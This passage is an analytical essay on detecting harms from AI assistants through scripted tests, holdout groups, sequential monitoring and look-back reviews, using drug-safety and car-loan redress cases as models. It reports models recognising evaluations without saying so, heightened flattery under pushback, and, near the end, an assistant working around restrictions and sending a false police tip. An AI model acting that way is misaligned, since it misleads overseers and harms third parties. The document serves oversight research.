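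A script contains only what its author thought of. Using questions that real people have typed helps, but it still leaves out those people's circumstances. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) used a language model to score the safety of health and money advice, first for an ordinary user and then for users with detailed profiles. The same answers scored about 5 out of 7 for an ordinary user and 3 out of 7 for highly vulnerable ones. Adding the personal details that people said they would probably mention did not close the gap. The scores were not formally checked against human experts, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. The scoring sheet should therefore describe the user's full circumstances, even when the script leaves them out. For example, advice to invest £4,000 may be reasonable in general but harmful to someone with an expensive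 overdraft they didn't mention.

Fixed scripts also can't react to what the assistant writes. Some testers instead use a language model to play the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 of these simulated users with 451 people and found that they were too cooperative and lacked realistic frustration, which made the assistants look more successful than they were. That would be a serious weakness in a test for flattery, since Anthropic found that Claude flattered users twice as often when they pushed back. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users were worst at standing in for speakers of African American and Indian English.

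*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more encouraging. In maths tutoring and document writing, ratings from simulated users with realistic profiles had a rank correlation of 0.7 with people's ratings. That may be good enough to rank assistants roughly, but not to estimate a failure rate, because simulated users could rank the assistants correctly and still rate them all too generously.

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute, which asked models after an interaction whether it had been a test. Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested without being asked in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11%, so a model that doesn't mention a test may still have noticed it. Some experiments found that noticing a test affected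 behaviour in different directions for different models, while another found very little effect.

Realistic tasks reduce the problem of assistants recognising tests. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that if test tasks match those in real use, any suspicion they raise should also arise in real use. A short savings question copied from a real user is probably realistic enough, but a script of twenty-one messages with five planted remarks may be easier to recognise as a test.

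An assistant's memory of earlier chats is harder to reproduce. Which? used a clean browser for each question in its 2025 test so that earlier searches could not affect the answers, but many real users have months of chats that the assistant can use. A user who once mentioned an overdraft might get better advice than the test suggests, while someone whose opinions the assistant has often praised might get more flattery. Testers could run each script on both a new account and one with several weeks of prepared conversations, or ask volunteers to run it on their own accounts.

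### Weighting scripts by real use

A failure rate in tests is not a prevalence in use, because testers tend to write more difficult questions than people usually ask. Weighting can correct for part of this. Suppose testers write equal numbers of scripts for three kinds of money question, with these invented results:

| Kind of question | Failure rate in tests | Share of real money questions |
|---|---|---|
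| How a product works | 2% | 80% |
| Which account pays the best rate | 30% | 15% |
| Whether the user qualifies for a benefit | 40% | 5% |

The unweighted average of the three failure rates is 24%. Weighting each rate by its share of real use gives 0.80 × 2% + 0.15 × 30% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 8%. The weights should come from a random sample of real conversations. Public collections of chats are a poor substitute because, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note of the two they used, they over-represent people interested in technology.

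The 8% is a good estimate only if the scripts within each row resemble what users ask. The company can check this by having people label a small random sample of real conversations about money. If they find failures in 3% of them, the scripts are probably too hard or the scoring too strict. Testers should publish the separate rates along with the weighted one, because few people ask about benefits but each of them could lose thousands of pounds.

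## Comparing what happens to users over time

A scripted test can show that an assistant recommends a bad savings account, but not whether anyone ends up with less money. For some harms, even a full record of one person's life would not show whether the product was the cause, because the same thing happens to many people who never used it. Investigators can find such harms only by comparing groups of people. The best-known example is the heart attacks caused by a painkiller.

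### Heart attacks nobody traced to a pill

Merck began selling rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 1999 as a treatment for arthritis and other pain. More than 80 million people took it before Merck withdrew it in September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein et al., 2026) studied British patients who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure after a rofecoxib prescription. Their average age was 74, and 42% had high blood pressure. Their doctors could attribute these events to age or high blood pressure, so they had little reason to suspect rofecoxib.

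The evidence that ended sales of rofecoxib came from a Merck trial testing whether three years of the drug would stop bowel polyps from returning. The trial gave 2,587 patients either rofecoxib or a placebo, according to *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008). *Failing the Public Health* (2004), a commentary in a medical journal, reports that 3.5% of the rofecoxib group had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 1.9% of the placebo group. That is about 45 people compared with 25. Around 20 of the 45 probably would not have had a heart attack or stroke without the drug, but nobody can identify which 20.

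There had been warnings before this discovery, which the commentary attributes to "happenstance". David Graham, a drug safety official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), described them to a Senate committee in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004* (Graham, 2004). In November 2000, Merck's VIGOR trial showed five times as many heart attacks among patients on high-dose rofecoxib as among those on naproxen, another painkiller. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib was harmful or naproxen was protective. About 18 months later, the FDA added the heart attack risk to the label, but not under "Warnings". Graham testified that doctors kept prescribing the high dose as often as before.

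Graham worried that even a small increase in risk could harm tens of thousands of people, because heart attacks are common and millions would take the drug. In a study that took nearly three years, Graham and the health care provider Kaiser Permanente examined the records of 1.39 million patients. KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says* reports that 26,748 of them had taken rofecoxib and 40,405 had taken its main competitor, Celebrex. Compared with Celebrex, high doses of rofecoxib raised the risk of heart attack and sudden cardiac death by a factor of 3.7, and low doses raised it by a factor of 1.5.

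Graham's team estimated from this study that rofecoxib had caused nearly 28,000 extra cases in the United States. Using the risks in Merck's trials, Graham estimated 88,000 to 139,000. The evidence that the drug did harm was much stronger than the evidence for any of these totals.

If VIGOR counts as detection, the detection lag was about a year and a half and the response lag nearly four years. Merck could fairly reply that nobody knew in 2000 which drug explained the difference. But researchers could answer that question, and by 2002 one study had reported that naproxen did not affect heart attack risk.

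### What medical records could have shown

Doctors' reports of suspected side effects were almost useless for detecting rofecoxib's heart attack risk. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, searched the World Health Organization's collection of such reports. The first report linking rofecoxib to a heart attack arrived in late 2003, and the total crossed the usual alarm threshold only in the last quarter of 2004, after the drug was withdrawn. Of the eventual 2,422 reports, 93% were made after the withdrawal about heart attacks that had happened before it, much as PPI complaints followed the publicity.

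Medical records are kept whether or not anyone suspects a drug of causing harm. Patadia and colleagues also used the records of about 30 million people in four European countries to compare heart attack rates when people were taking rofecoxib and when they were not. By the third quarter of 2000, the rate was 4.5 times as high with the drug, though the ratio later settled at around 2. The early figure can't be taken at face value, because the method did not correct for other differences between people who took the drug and people who didn't. Researchers at the time would also have had to wait six months to a year for the data.

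Moslemzadeh and colleagues were more careful, and they got two different answers from the same British records. They first matched 3,218 rofecoxib users who had had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with 10,745 other users of the same age and sex at the same doctor's practice. Current users had an 18% higher risk of these events than people who had stopped more than six months earlier. With this method, the link would have become statistically significant three years after the drug's launch.

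The second method, a case-crossover design, compares each patient with themselves. It tests whether patients were more likely to be taking rofecoxib in the three months before the event than in earlier three-month periods. Anything fixed about a person, such as their genes or a lifelong condition, cancels out. This gave an 83% higher risk, and the result was significant after two years. But the design can exaggerate the danger of a new drug, because patients are more likely to be taking it in later months whether or not it harms them. The 83% is encouragingly close to what the placebo trial found, but the estimate after two years, nearly a fourfold risk, is much harder to believe.

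### Car loans that looked normal

A borrower who pays too much interest on a car loan is in a similar position to the patient. The contract correctly lists the rate and the total cost, but it can't show what the same borrower would have paid if the dealer had no incentive to charge more.

The FCA estimated the missing figure in its 2019 analysis of about 1,000 loan agreements that 20 lenders, with around 60% of the market, made between January 2017 and July 2018. It used flat-fee loans as its baseline because a dealer on a flat fee, unlike one on a rate-linked commission, gained nothing by raising the customer's interest rate.

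The two sets of borrowers differed, so the FCA used a statistical model to adjust for the customer's age, income and credit score; the loan's type, size, length and size relative to the car's value; and the kind of lender and dealer. Under one of the rate-linked schemes, a typical £10,000 four-year loan with commission at the 75th percentile carried about £1,100 more interest than one with commission at the 25th percentile, an increase of half. The FCA separately estimated the gap between rate-linked and flat-fee loans at £300 million a year across 560,000 customers, or roughly £540 each.

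The estimate depends on flat-fee borrowers being comparable to the others after the model adjusts for their differences. The adjustment was large, because flat fees covered about 60% of lending to people with poor credit, while rate-linked schemes covered about 75% of lending to people with mid-range credit. The estimate also assumes that the sampled loans resembled each lender's other loans. And if some dealers cut the price of the car to win a customer and made the money back on the loan, those customers lost less than the interest suggests.

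A subtler problem is that lenders calculated the rate-linked commission from the interest rate, so anything that raised the rate, including a risk the FCA had not measured, would also raise the commission, even if the dealer had behaved perfectly. The FCA's best answer is its evidence on credit scores. Differences in credit score accounted for about 69% of the variation in interest rates with flat fees, but almost none under one rate-linked scheme. Credit scores should still have mattered under that scheme if lenders had been charging for risk.

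### Holdout groups and staggered releases

The company behind an assistant can avoid most of this adjusting because it can randomly assign users to different versions. When it launches a new model, it can keep a random holdout group, say 1% of users, on the old one for three months. Apart from chance differences, the two groups will then match even on traits that nobody thought to measure.

The harder problem is dilution. Suppose the new model introduces the poor savings advice, which costs £20 to one user in 2,000. Averaged over all users, the loss is a penny each. People's yearly interest varies far more than that. If its standard deviation, a measure of how widely people differ, is £100, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference *δ* is:

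*n* ≈ 15.7 × 100² / *δ*²

The table applies this to the savings example. The last row uses the equivalent formula for percentages and assumes that 5% of savers would have chosen a poor account anyway.

| People compared | What the company measures | Difference | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | Interest earned in a year | 1p | 1.6 billion |
| Users who asked about savings | Interest earned in a year | 20p | 3.9 million |
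| Users who asked about savings | Whether they opened a poorly paying account | 5% against 6% | 8,200 |

The first comparison would need more people than use ChatGPT. Any large company could run the third, and it detects the same fault. Choosing an outcome close to the advice therefore matters more than having a huge sample. The company must select people by what they asked, before the assistant replied, because selecting them by the advice they received would make the two groups no longer comparable.

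The company can't tell from the chat which account someone opened, so it could survey users in both groups three months later, or ask their permission to link the chat to bank records. It should check that the two groups reply at similar rates, because if one group mostly ignores the survey, the company loses much of the benefit of random assignment.

A staggered release is easier to fit into normal business. The company randomly assigns users to, say, five groups and gives the new model to one more group each week. Until the last group gets it, the company can compare users who have the new model with users who don't, so this method catches only effects that appear within weeks. OpenAI's A/B tests of the sycophantic GPT-4o update made a similar comparison, but the company tracked ratings and usage. Asking both groups a month later whether they had acted on ChatGPT's advice, and whether they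 regretted it, would have measured something closer to harm.

### A month with ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the most informative public experiment on how an assistant affects its users. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment in full. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combines it with an analysis of more than 3 million real conversations.

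The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and paid $100 to those who finished. They randomly assigned each person a way of chatting (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or free choice), which made nine groups of about 109 people each. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and compulsive use.

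On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month and saw slightly less of other people. Everyone in the study used ChatGPT, so the study can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues suggest that holidays or the season could explain them.

People who spent the most time using ChatGPT ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent. Participants chose how long to use it, so this doesn't show that ChatGPT caused these changes. Those who began with less of a social life tended to use it slightly more. The analysis adjusted for people's starting scores, but not for what happened to them during the month. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might well have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more.

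The random assignment gives firmer evidence about voice, although the differences were small. Among people who spent the same time with ChatGPT, those with a voice scored 0.03 to 0.04 points lower on a 1-to-4 loneliness scale than those with text. The standard deviation of starting scores was 0.77. But the engaging voice raised average use from 4.35 to 6.16 minutes a day, so holding time constant leaves out any harm the voice could do by increasing use. A company deciding whether to launch the voice would want the difference between the groups without adjusting for time spent.

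Drop-outs weaken the result further. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished. If people who felt worse were more likely to leave one group than another, the people left in each group were no longer comparable.

The analysis of real conversations is most useful for showing how comparisons can mislead without random assignment. On the live service, most of the classifiers for emotional content fired three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. That gap did not reappear in the experiment, which assigned people to voice or text at random. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want emotional conversation tend to choose voice, which an investigator with only the live data might have mistaken for an effect of voice itself.

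Emotional use was also very uneven. Among roughly 6,000 heavy users, most triggered a typical classifier in less than 1% of their conversations, while a few triggered it in more than half. Phang and colleagues warn that a platform-wide average could hide an effect on such a small group, and they recommend studying the heaviest users directly.

### Trials and panels since then

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) shows why a comparison group is useful. This semester-long randomised trial at several institutions tested an AI programme intended to improve well-being. Loneliness fell in both groups, as one might expect when students settle in, but it fell more steeply in the group with the programme. Anyone who had followed only that group would have credited the AI with the whole fall. The benefit looks real, but it may not carry over to a general assistant that wasn't built to improve well-being.

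*Living with AI Companions* (2026) found the opposite pattern. It twice surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people had less contact with other humans. Following the same people over time is better than a single survey, which can't show what came first. But average use fell between the two surveys, so the people who kept up their use were unusual, and whatever kept them using the service may also have lowered their well-being.

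Other research is just as divided. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to attachment, summarises some studies that link companion chatbots to greater loneliness and others in which chatbots relieved loneliness about as well as human contact did. These results can all be true of different people and products. The most likely explanation is that average effects are small and a minority of users fare much worse, but so far the evidence for that minority comes mainly from people who chose how much to use the chatbots.

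None of these studies tested whether people lose skills or make worse decisions. To test for lost skills, researchers could give randomly chosen students an assistant for a term and then have all the students take an exam without it. To test for worse decisions, they could give people a choice with a known best answer, such as which of ten savings accounts suits a particular household, and compare those who got advice from the new model with those who got it from the old one.

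### Checking every week

A company with a holdout group will want to look at the results often, and each look is another chance of a false alarm. If nothing is wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year of separate weekly tests at the 5% level is:

1 − 0.95^52 ≈ 93%

If each test uses all the data collected so far, successive tests share data and the chance of at least one false alarm is lower, at about a third. That is still several times the 5% the company thought it had accepted. Staff who have investigated two or three false alarms may pay little attention to the next one.

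American vaccine safety researchers faced this problem when they began to receive weekly data from health records. They adopted the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, which sets a higher bar for every look so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole period stays at 5%. Kulldorff and Silva (2017), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give the formula. If *μ* is the number of bad outcomes expected so far and *c* is the larger number observed, the score is:

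score = (*μ* − *c*) + *c* × ln(*c* / *μ*)

The score is zero when the observed count *c* is no larger than the expected count *μ*, and it grows as *c* rises further above *μ*. Before starting, the investigators set a limit on how long to monitor, measured in expected events, and look up the score that will count as a signal. For a limit of 20 expected events, that score is 3.63.

Suppose a company follows a panel of users who ask about state benefits. With the old model, one person a week missed a claim deadline after following the assistant's advice. The true rate has doubled to two a week under the new model, which the company plans to monitor for 20 weeks.

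| Week | Expected so far | Observed so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 6 | 11 | 1.67 |
| 8 | 8 | 16 | 3.09 |
| 9 | 9 | 18 | 3.48 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 3.86 |

The score passes 3.63 in week 10, giving the company a signal. An ordinary 5% test would have given one in week 6, because 11 or more cases would occur by chance only about 4% of the time when 6 are expected. Using the score takes four weeks longer here but produces fewer false alarms.

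Part of that delay is avoidable. The standard test can signal after a single early event, which is rarely a good reason to act. Kulldorff and Silva show that if investigators require at least three events, they can lower the threshold to 3.29 without adding false alarms. In the example, the signal would come in week 9.

Small increases take much longer to detect. With a limit of 20 expected events, the standard test has a 92% chance of detecting a doubled rate but only a 45% chance of detecting a 50% increase. Raising the limit to 100 expected events raises the chance of detecting a 50% increase to 98%. To detect a 5% increase, which could still harm a great many people, investigators would typically need more than 3,000 expected events. A company with hundreds of millions of users might reach that number in days if it could learn the users' outcomes.

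*Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007) tested the method on old records from nine American health plans. The method detected four of five known drug harms, between 13 and 39 months after monitoring began, and raised no false alarms for two harmless pairings of a drug and an illness. But the researchers already knew which drugs and illnesses to pair, and two harmless pairings are too few to judge how often the method would raise false alarms.

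MaxSPRT protects only against chance, so a wrong expected number can produce a false signal or hide a real one, however high the threshold is. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early trial run in which an older whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what earlier studies had suggested. Recorded seizures had been rising over the years, probably because the health plans had got better at collecting data, and that made the newer vaccine look worse. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* also used background rates for its month-by-month monitoring. For an assistant, a holdout group observed over the same weeks is a better comparison than last year's figures, and some versions of the test compare two groups directly.

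Late corrections are also a problem because, as *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out, these tests assume that data from earlier looks will not change. If some users report a missed deadline two months late, the count for week 6 will keep rising after the company has tested it. A simple remedy is to wait until most of the reports are in, but this lengthens the detection lag.

The 5% threshold is a choice, and a company could reasonably accept more false alarms at the stage where a signal only starts an investigation. A false alarm about an assistant might take up a few days of staff time, while a missed harm could cost millions of people money. Graham told the Senate that by demanding 95% certainty of harm, the FDA was treating a gun with 90 bullets in 100 chambers as if it were unloaded. His objection to demanding so much certainty is sound, although the comparison isn't literally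 correct, because a result that just misses the 5% level doesn't mean a 90% chance that the drug is harmful.

### When the comparison breaks down

Researchers could compare people on rofecoxib with people who had never taken it, but there may soon be few adults who never use an AI assistant, and those few will be unusual in other ways. A company can still compare one model with another, as Graham compared rofecoxib with Celebrex, but this can't reveal a fault that both models share. Paying randomly chosen volunteers to give up assistants for a month would create an unexposed group. However, such a study would measure the effect of stopping, and someone who has forgotten how to write a cover letter may do worse that month than someone who never had an assistant.

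People also switch products. If 40% of the holdout group get the same poor savings advice from a rival assistant, the difference in the earlier example shrinks from one percentage point to 0.6, and the number of people needed to detect it nearly triples. The company should ask users in both groups which other assistants they use. It should not drop those who use a rival, because the new model may be why they switched.

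An average can hide harm to some users when others benefit. If nine in ten users gain 0.1 points on a well-being scale and the tenth loses 0.9, the average change is zero. Investigators can look separately at groups such as heavy users or people who were lonely at the start, but they should name those groups beforehand to limit false alarms from making many comparisons. When the same person gains and loses, as with the saver who earns £140 more than before but £20 less than they could have, a comparison with people who had no advice will show only the gain. To detect the £20 shortfall, the company has to compare its model with one that gives better advice.

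Slow outcomes are hard to study because models change so quickly. Loss of skill might take three years to appear, and no company will keep users on the same model for that long. A company can keep a list of who got which model first and invite those people to take a survey or skills test later. This works only if getting a model a few months early makes a lasting difference, which it won't for many harms. A panel that gives some volunteers a more cautious version of each new model, year after year, would be a better test of slow harms, though expensive.

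Phang and colleagues hold that people should know about any experiment on their emotional well-being and agree to take part. That is right for a study that makes a chatbot more seductive to see who becomes dependent, but it is less clear that a holdout group that keeps last month's model needs the same protection. The company was going to change the product for everyone without asking, and if it launches without a comparison group, it exposes more people to the change and learns less. Requiring consent for every holdout would also limit the comparison to volunteers.

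A reasonable rule would let companies withhold an untested change from randomly chosen users, provided they tell users that they do this. It would require consent for surveys about people's lives, for linking their data to outside records, and for any version the company expects to be worse. Once a company knows that its savings advice is wrong, it should correct the advice for everyone, even if leaving the error in place for 1% of users would have given a better estimate of the damage.

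## Going back over past conversations

Correcting bad savings advice protects people who ask later, but doesn't help those who already followed it. A company needs a look-back review to find them, including those who never complained.

Live monitoring can check only for harms that somebody has already thought of. If a company starts testing for a tilt towards one bank in October, monitoring will measure the tilt only from then on. By checking old conversations, the company can also work out when the tilt began, which update introduced it and roughly how many people it affected. The British regulator's review of car loans shows how much a look-back review can establish from old records and how gaps in those records limit its findings.

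### 4,041 car loan files

In 2019, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) estimated the cost to customers of "discretionary commission" arrangements, which let car dealers earn more by charging higher interest. It banned these arrangements from January 2021. The ban did not help people who had already borrowed, and the FCA still did not know what dealers had told them about the commission. It began reviewing old loan files in 2024. The FCA's *Diagnostic report* (2026) describes the method and results.

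| Type of commission | Lenders | How the FCA chose the lenders | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary | 11 | Highest risk of harm | 3,263 |
| Discretionary | 12 others | At random within size groups | 70 |
| Other, for comparison only | The same 11 | Highest risk of harm | 109 |
| Other | 36 | The largest, plus a random choice of smaller ones | 599 |

The FCA picked the eleven lenders partly by their number of loans and partly by complaints to the ombudsman. These lenders made about two thirds of all car loans by value, which limits how much choosing the riskiest firms could exaggerate the problem. The FCA used the twelve other lenders to check whether the eleven were unusual. Reviewers drew each lender's files at random, spread across the years and types of commission.

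An outside firm reviewed the files from the eleven lenders, using a 107-item form that covered the loan terms, the range of rates the dealer could have charged, the commission, and any evidence that the customer knew about it. For each answer, reviewers also recorded the source, such as a signed agreement or a screenshot from the lender's system. The firm recorded only facts and left the FCA to decide whether a lender had broken the rules. This division is sensible because a lender can dispute a fact without reopening the argument about fairness.

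FCA staff rechecked about 8% of the discretionary files in batches while the work was under way, so they could correct misunderstandings before reviewers repeated them in thousands of files. The FCA learned from an early batch that some lenders set their limits using a different measure of interest from the one on the form, and added questions to cover it. Lenders could challenge the findings on a tenth of the files and comment on a draft report. Lenders filled in the form themselves for the 599 files with other kinds of commission. That is a weaker arrangement, although the FCA checked the documents behind their answers on disclosure.

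#### How precise the sample was

The statistician Susan Purdon, who advised the FCA, first suggested about 100 files per lender, which would give a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The outside firm wanted about 300, for a margin of about six points. Purdon agreed because the larger number would allow comparisons between years.

The main text of the report gives the margin of error as 1%, which can't be right for a single lender, because a margin of one percentage point would take about 9,600 files from each. The confusion probably comes from the exact sample size, 299, which gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of something that occurs in 1% of files. The sample was therefore large enough to detect an uncommon practice at each lender, but not to measure a common one to within a percentage point.

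The 12 other lenders supplied far less evidence, with only 70 files between them. Purdon had recommended 150 files from 30 firms, but about two thirds of the firms on the list turned out not to use discretionary commission. If half of the 70 files had shown a particular practice, the true share among these lenders could have been from 36% to 64%.

### What the missing documents hid

None of the 3,333 discretionary files contained evidence that the dealer had told the customer about the discretionary arrangement or that the customer had learned the amount of commission. Reviewers initially marked eleven files as disclosing the arrangement, but the FCA treated those marks as errors. Even if all eleven had been correct, the disclosure rate would have been 0.3%.

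In 1,338 of the files with a recorded answer, or 40%, reviewers found no sign that the customer had been told about commission. The FCA accepts that these files can't show whether the dealer disclosed it. The dealer may have explained it aloud, or on paper that somebody later threw away. The other 1,988 files are more informative. They contained some statement that the dealer might or would receive commission, but none of those statements mentioned that the dealer could raise the interest rate to earn more. The FCA was generous to lenders in counting 375 of these files, where the only evidence was a standard document without the customer's name or signature.

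The 60% share of files with some disclosure also isn't an estimate for the whole market, because each of the eleven lenders supplied about 299 files regardless of how many loans it had made, and the percentage gives every file equal weight.

The oldest files contained the least information. Reviewers found that 3 of 86 files from 2007 included a statement that commission might be paid, compared with 296 of 326 from 2018. Dealers probably did disclose commission more often over time, because lenders started to produce guidance on disclosure around 2012. But lenders typically delete records six years after a loan ends, and many dealers have closed, so some of the apparent improvement must come from lost records, and it is no longer possible to tell how much.

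Missing records also made it hard to work out what individual customers had lost. In 1,803 of the 3,333 files, reviewers could not find the lowest annual percentage rate (APR) the dealer could have offered that customer. Without that figure, they could see the rate the customer paid but not how much the dealer had raised it.

The FCA argues that the gaps did not affect its overall analysis because the sample had a sufficient margin of error. This is a poor argument because a larger sample would have had the same gaps. The finding on discretionary commission still holds because nearly 2,000 files had the relevant documents and all of them supported it.

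#### A question added after the review

In August 2025, a UK Supreme Court judgment drew attention to a practice that the form had not properly covered. Some contracts gave one lender a right of first refusal, so the dealer had to offer each customer to that lender before trying any other. A dealer with such a contract sometimes told customers that it chose from a panel of lenders.

The FCA could ask the new question because it still had the files. It reread 570 files that included the contract between lender and dealer, and found a right of first refusal in 164. Customers had been told about it in 16 of these and not told in 77. In the other 71, the customer documents were missing.

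The FCA reported the 77 as 13.5% of the 570 files and at first used that rate to estimate how many loans were affected. But 13.5% is a minimum. If the 71 incomplete files were like the 93 complete ones, the share would be about 24%. In another 119 files, reviewers couldn't tell whether the right existed. A fairer summary would have given the minimum and the range of possible rates above it.

Even the published counts need checking. For loans with other kinds of commission, the 2026 summary gives 32 undisclosed cases out of 295, or 9.5%. The earlier version, the FCA's *Diagnostic report* (2025), lists 28 undisclosed cases and 32 disclosed ones. Since 28 out of 295 is 9.5%, somebody probably copied the wrong number into the summary.

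### From old files to compensation

In March 2026, the FCA (2026) confirmed a compensation scheme for loans made between April 2007 and November 2024. It estimated that 12.1 million agreements were eligible for an average of £829 each. Lenders would pay about £10 billion if everyone eligible took part, but the FCA expects 75% to do so, for a total of £7.5 billion.

Customers qualify if nobody properly told them about a discretionary commission, an unusually high commission or an exclusive tie to one lender. Exceptions include interest-free loans and very small commissions. Most people would receive, with interest, the average of the commission on their loan and an estimate of what they overpaid. For loans from April 2014 onwards, the estimate assumes that a fair APR would have been 17% lower, or 8.3% for a customer who paid 10%.

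The 17% comes from comparing loans made between 2017 and 2021. For loans made before April 2014, the FCA raised the reduction to 21%. It had little data from those years, but it had evidence that more harmful kinds of commission were common then. It chose a figure about midway between 17% and 26%, the reduction that would on average repay the whole commission. The FCA had to make some such judgement once the records had gone, but the judgement is easy to attack. Lenders have accused the regulator of having "worked backwards" to justify the scheme (Norman, 2026, *FCA 'worked backwards' to justify car finance redress, say lenders*).

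#### Reaching people who never complained

The scheme makes lenders look for people who are owed money. According to the FCA's *Millions of car finance customers to get payouts this year* (2026), lenders have until the end of 2026 to contact eligible customers with newer loans who have not complained, and until the end of February 2027 for older loans. In the PPI case, most eligible customers who had not complained either heard from a claims company or were not contacted at all.

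Customers who receive a letter may still not be paid. The FCA had proposed treating customers who did not respond to a settlement offer as having accepted it, but the final rules require them to accept actively, as the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) explains. On the FCA's estimate of take-up, about three million eligible agreements would go uncompensated, worth some £2.5 billion. Treating silence as acceptance would have compensated more people, but it would also have bound customers who hadn't read the offer and might have won more in court.

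#### The scheme in court

Three lenders and a consumer group, Consumer Voice, have challenged the scheme, and the Upper Tribunal, the court hearing the case, suspended parts of the scheme on 2 July, according to the FCA's *PS26/3* (2026). Lenders don't have to calculate or pay compensation until the case ends. *Tribunal extends motor finance challenge hearing to 3 March with redress suspended* (Wraight, 2026) reports that they must still identify the affected loans and collect the commission data. This requirement is important because records could otherwise keep disappearing during the case.

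The hearing will run from 16 February to 3 March 2027. Law360's *FCA Motor Finance Scheme Dispute Delayed To February 2027* attributes the delay to the tribunal's decision to allow expert evidence and require the FCA to disclose more about its calculations. The FCA expects payments to begin in 2027 if it wins and nobody appeals.

On 26 November, the FCA admitted that it had miscategorised a small group of loans when it calculated the 17%. It expects the correction to move the figure by less than one percentage point in either direction and to change average compensation by less than £10 per agreement (Wraight, 2026, *FCA admits motor finance categorisation errors*). Across the roughly nine million agreements on which the FCA expects lenders to pay out, £10 each would total about £90 million. The FCA also asked Barclays to pause the settlement offers it had been making.

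The regulator found the mistake while preparing its response to the legal challenges, according to Business Quarter's *FCA identifies motor finance calculation errors* (2026). It had rechecked hundreds of loan files by hand, but didn't notice an error in sorting the much larger data set behind the calculation until opponents were about to examine it. An outside statistician with the same data and no stake in the result might have found the error before the scheme began.

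The ban took effect about two years after the FCA's 2019 findings. Payments that begin in 2027 would come about eight years after those findings, and the delay gave lenders and dealers more time to delete files.

### Screening every account

A sample of files can show how common a fault is, but it identifies only the affected customers who are in it. To find the rest, a company has to search all its records, usually with an automatic rule.

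Wells Fargo, an American bank, went back over its past accounts after staff under pressure to meet sales targets had opened accounts that customers never asked for. Consultants screened 93.5 million accounts opened between 2011 and 2015 and flagged about 2.1 million as possibly unauthorised. In August 2017, the bank announced the results of a wider screen, which covered 165 million accounts opened between January 2009 and September 2016. The consultants flagged about 3.5 million of these, or 2%, and found that about 190,000 of the flagged accounts had cost customers fees.

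The screen relied on signs in the account records, such as money that moved into a new account and soon moved back out. Staff had moved money this way to make accounts look active. Such a rule will flag some customers who opened an account themselves and then changed their minds, and it will miss unauthorised accounts that customers discovered and decided to use. The second screen flagged about 450,000 accounts that the first had missed in the years both covered. The bank also found about 528,000 possibly unauthorised enrolments in its online bill payment service, which a search of accounts alone would not have revealed.

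Wells Fargo could have found out how much the rule missed by asking a few thousand randomly chosen customers with unflagged accounts whether they had opened those accounts.

### Looking back at an assistant

AI companies have already started to search their models' past activity. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

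These were isolated acts rather than diffuse harm. A false tip is recognisable from a single record, and somebody outside the company received it. Poor savings advice would look ordinary in the same logs. Detecting and reporting a message sent to the police took two months, so a company shouldn't expect to find the savings problem by accident.

#### Keeping a sample

The company has to start saving conversations before anyone knows what the harm is. If an assistant has 100 million conversations a day and the company saves one in 10,000 at random, it saves 10,000 a day. Someone who has 500 conversations a year would have about a one in twenty chance of appearing in that year's sample.

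For each conversation, reviewers need a record of the model version, the company's standing instructions, whether memory was on, any web pages the assistant read and any advertising shown. A reviewer can't judge a savings account recommendation without knowing what savings accounts paid that day. Similarly, in the car loan review, the FCA could not measure a dealer's mark-up without knowing the lowest available rate.

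An AI company has a major advantage over a car lender because transcripts contain the assistant's exact words. The FCA had to infer from leaflets and contracts what a dealer had told the customer.

#### Scoring it again

When somebody defines a new harm, the company runs a classifier for it over the whole stored sample, including months before the suspected start. It should use the same classifier throughout. People then check the results by hand and correct the count as they would for live monitoring.

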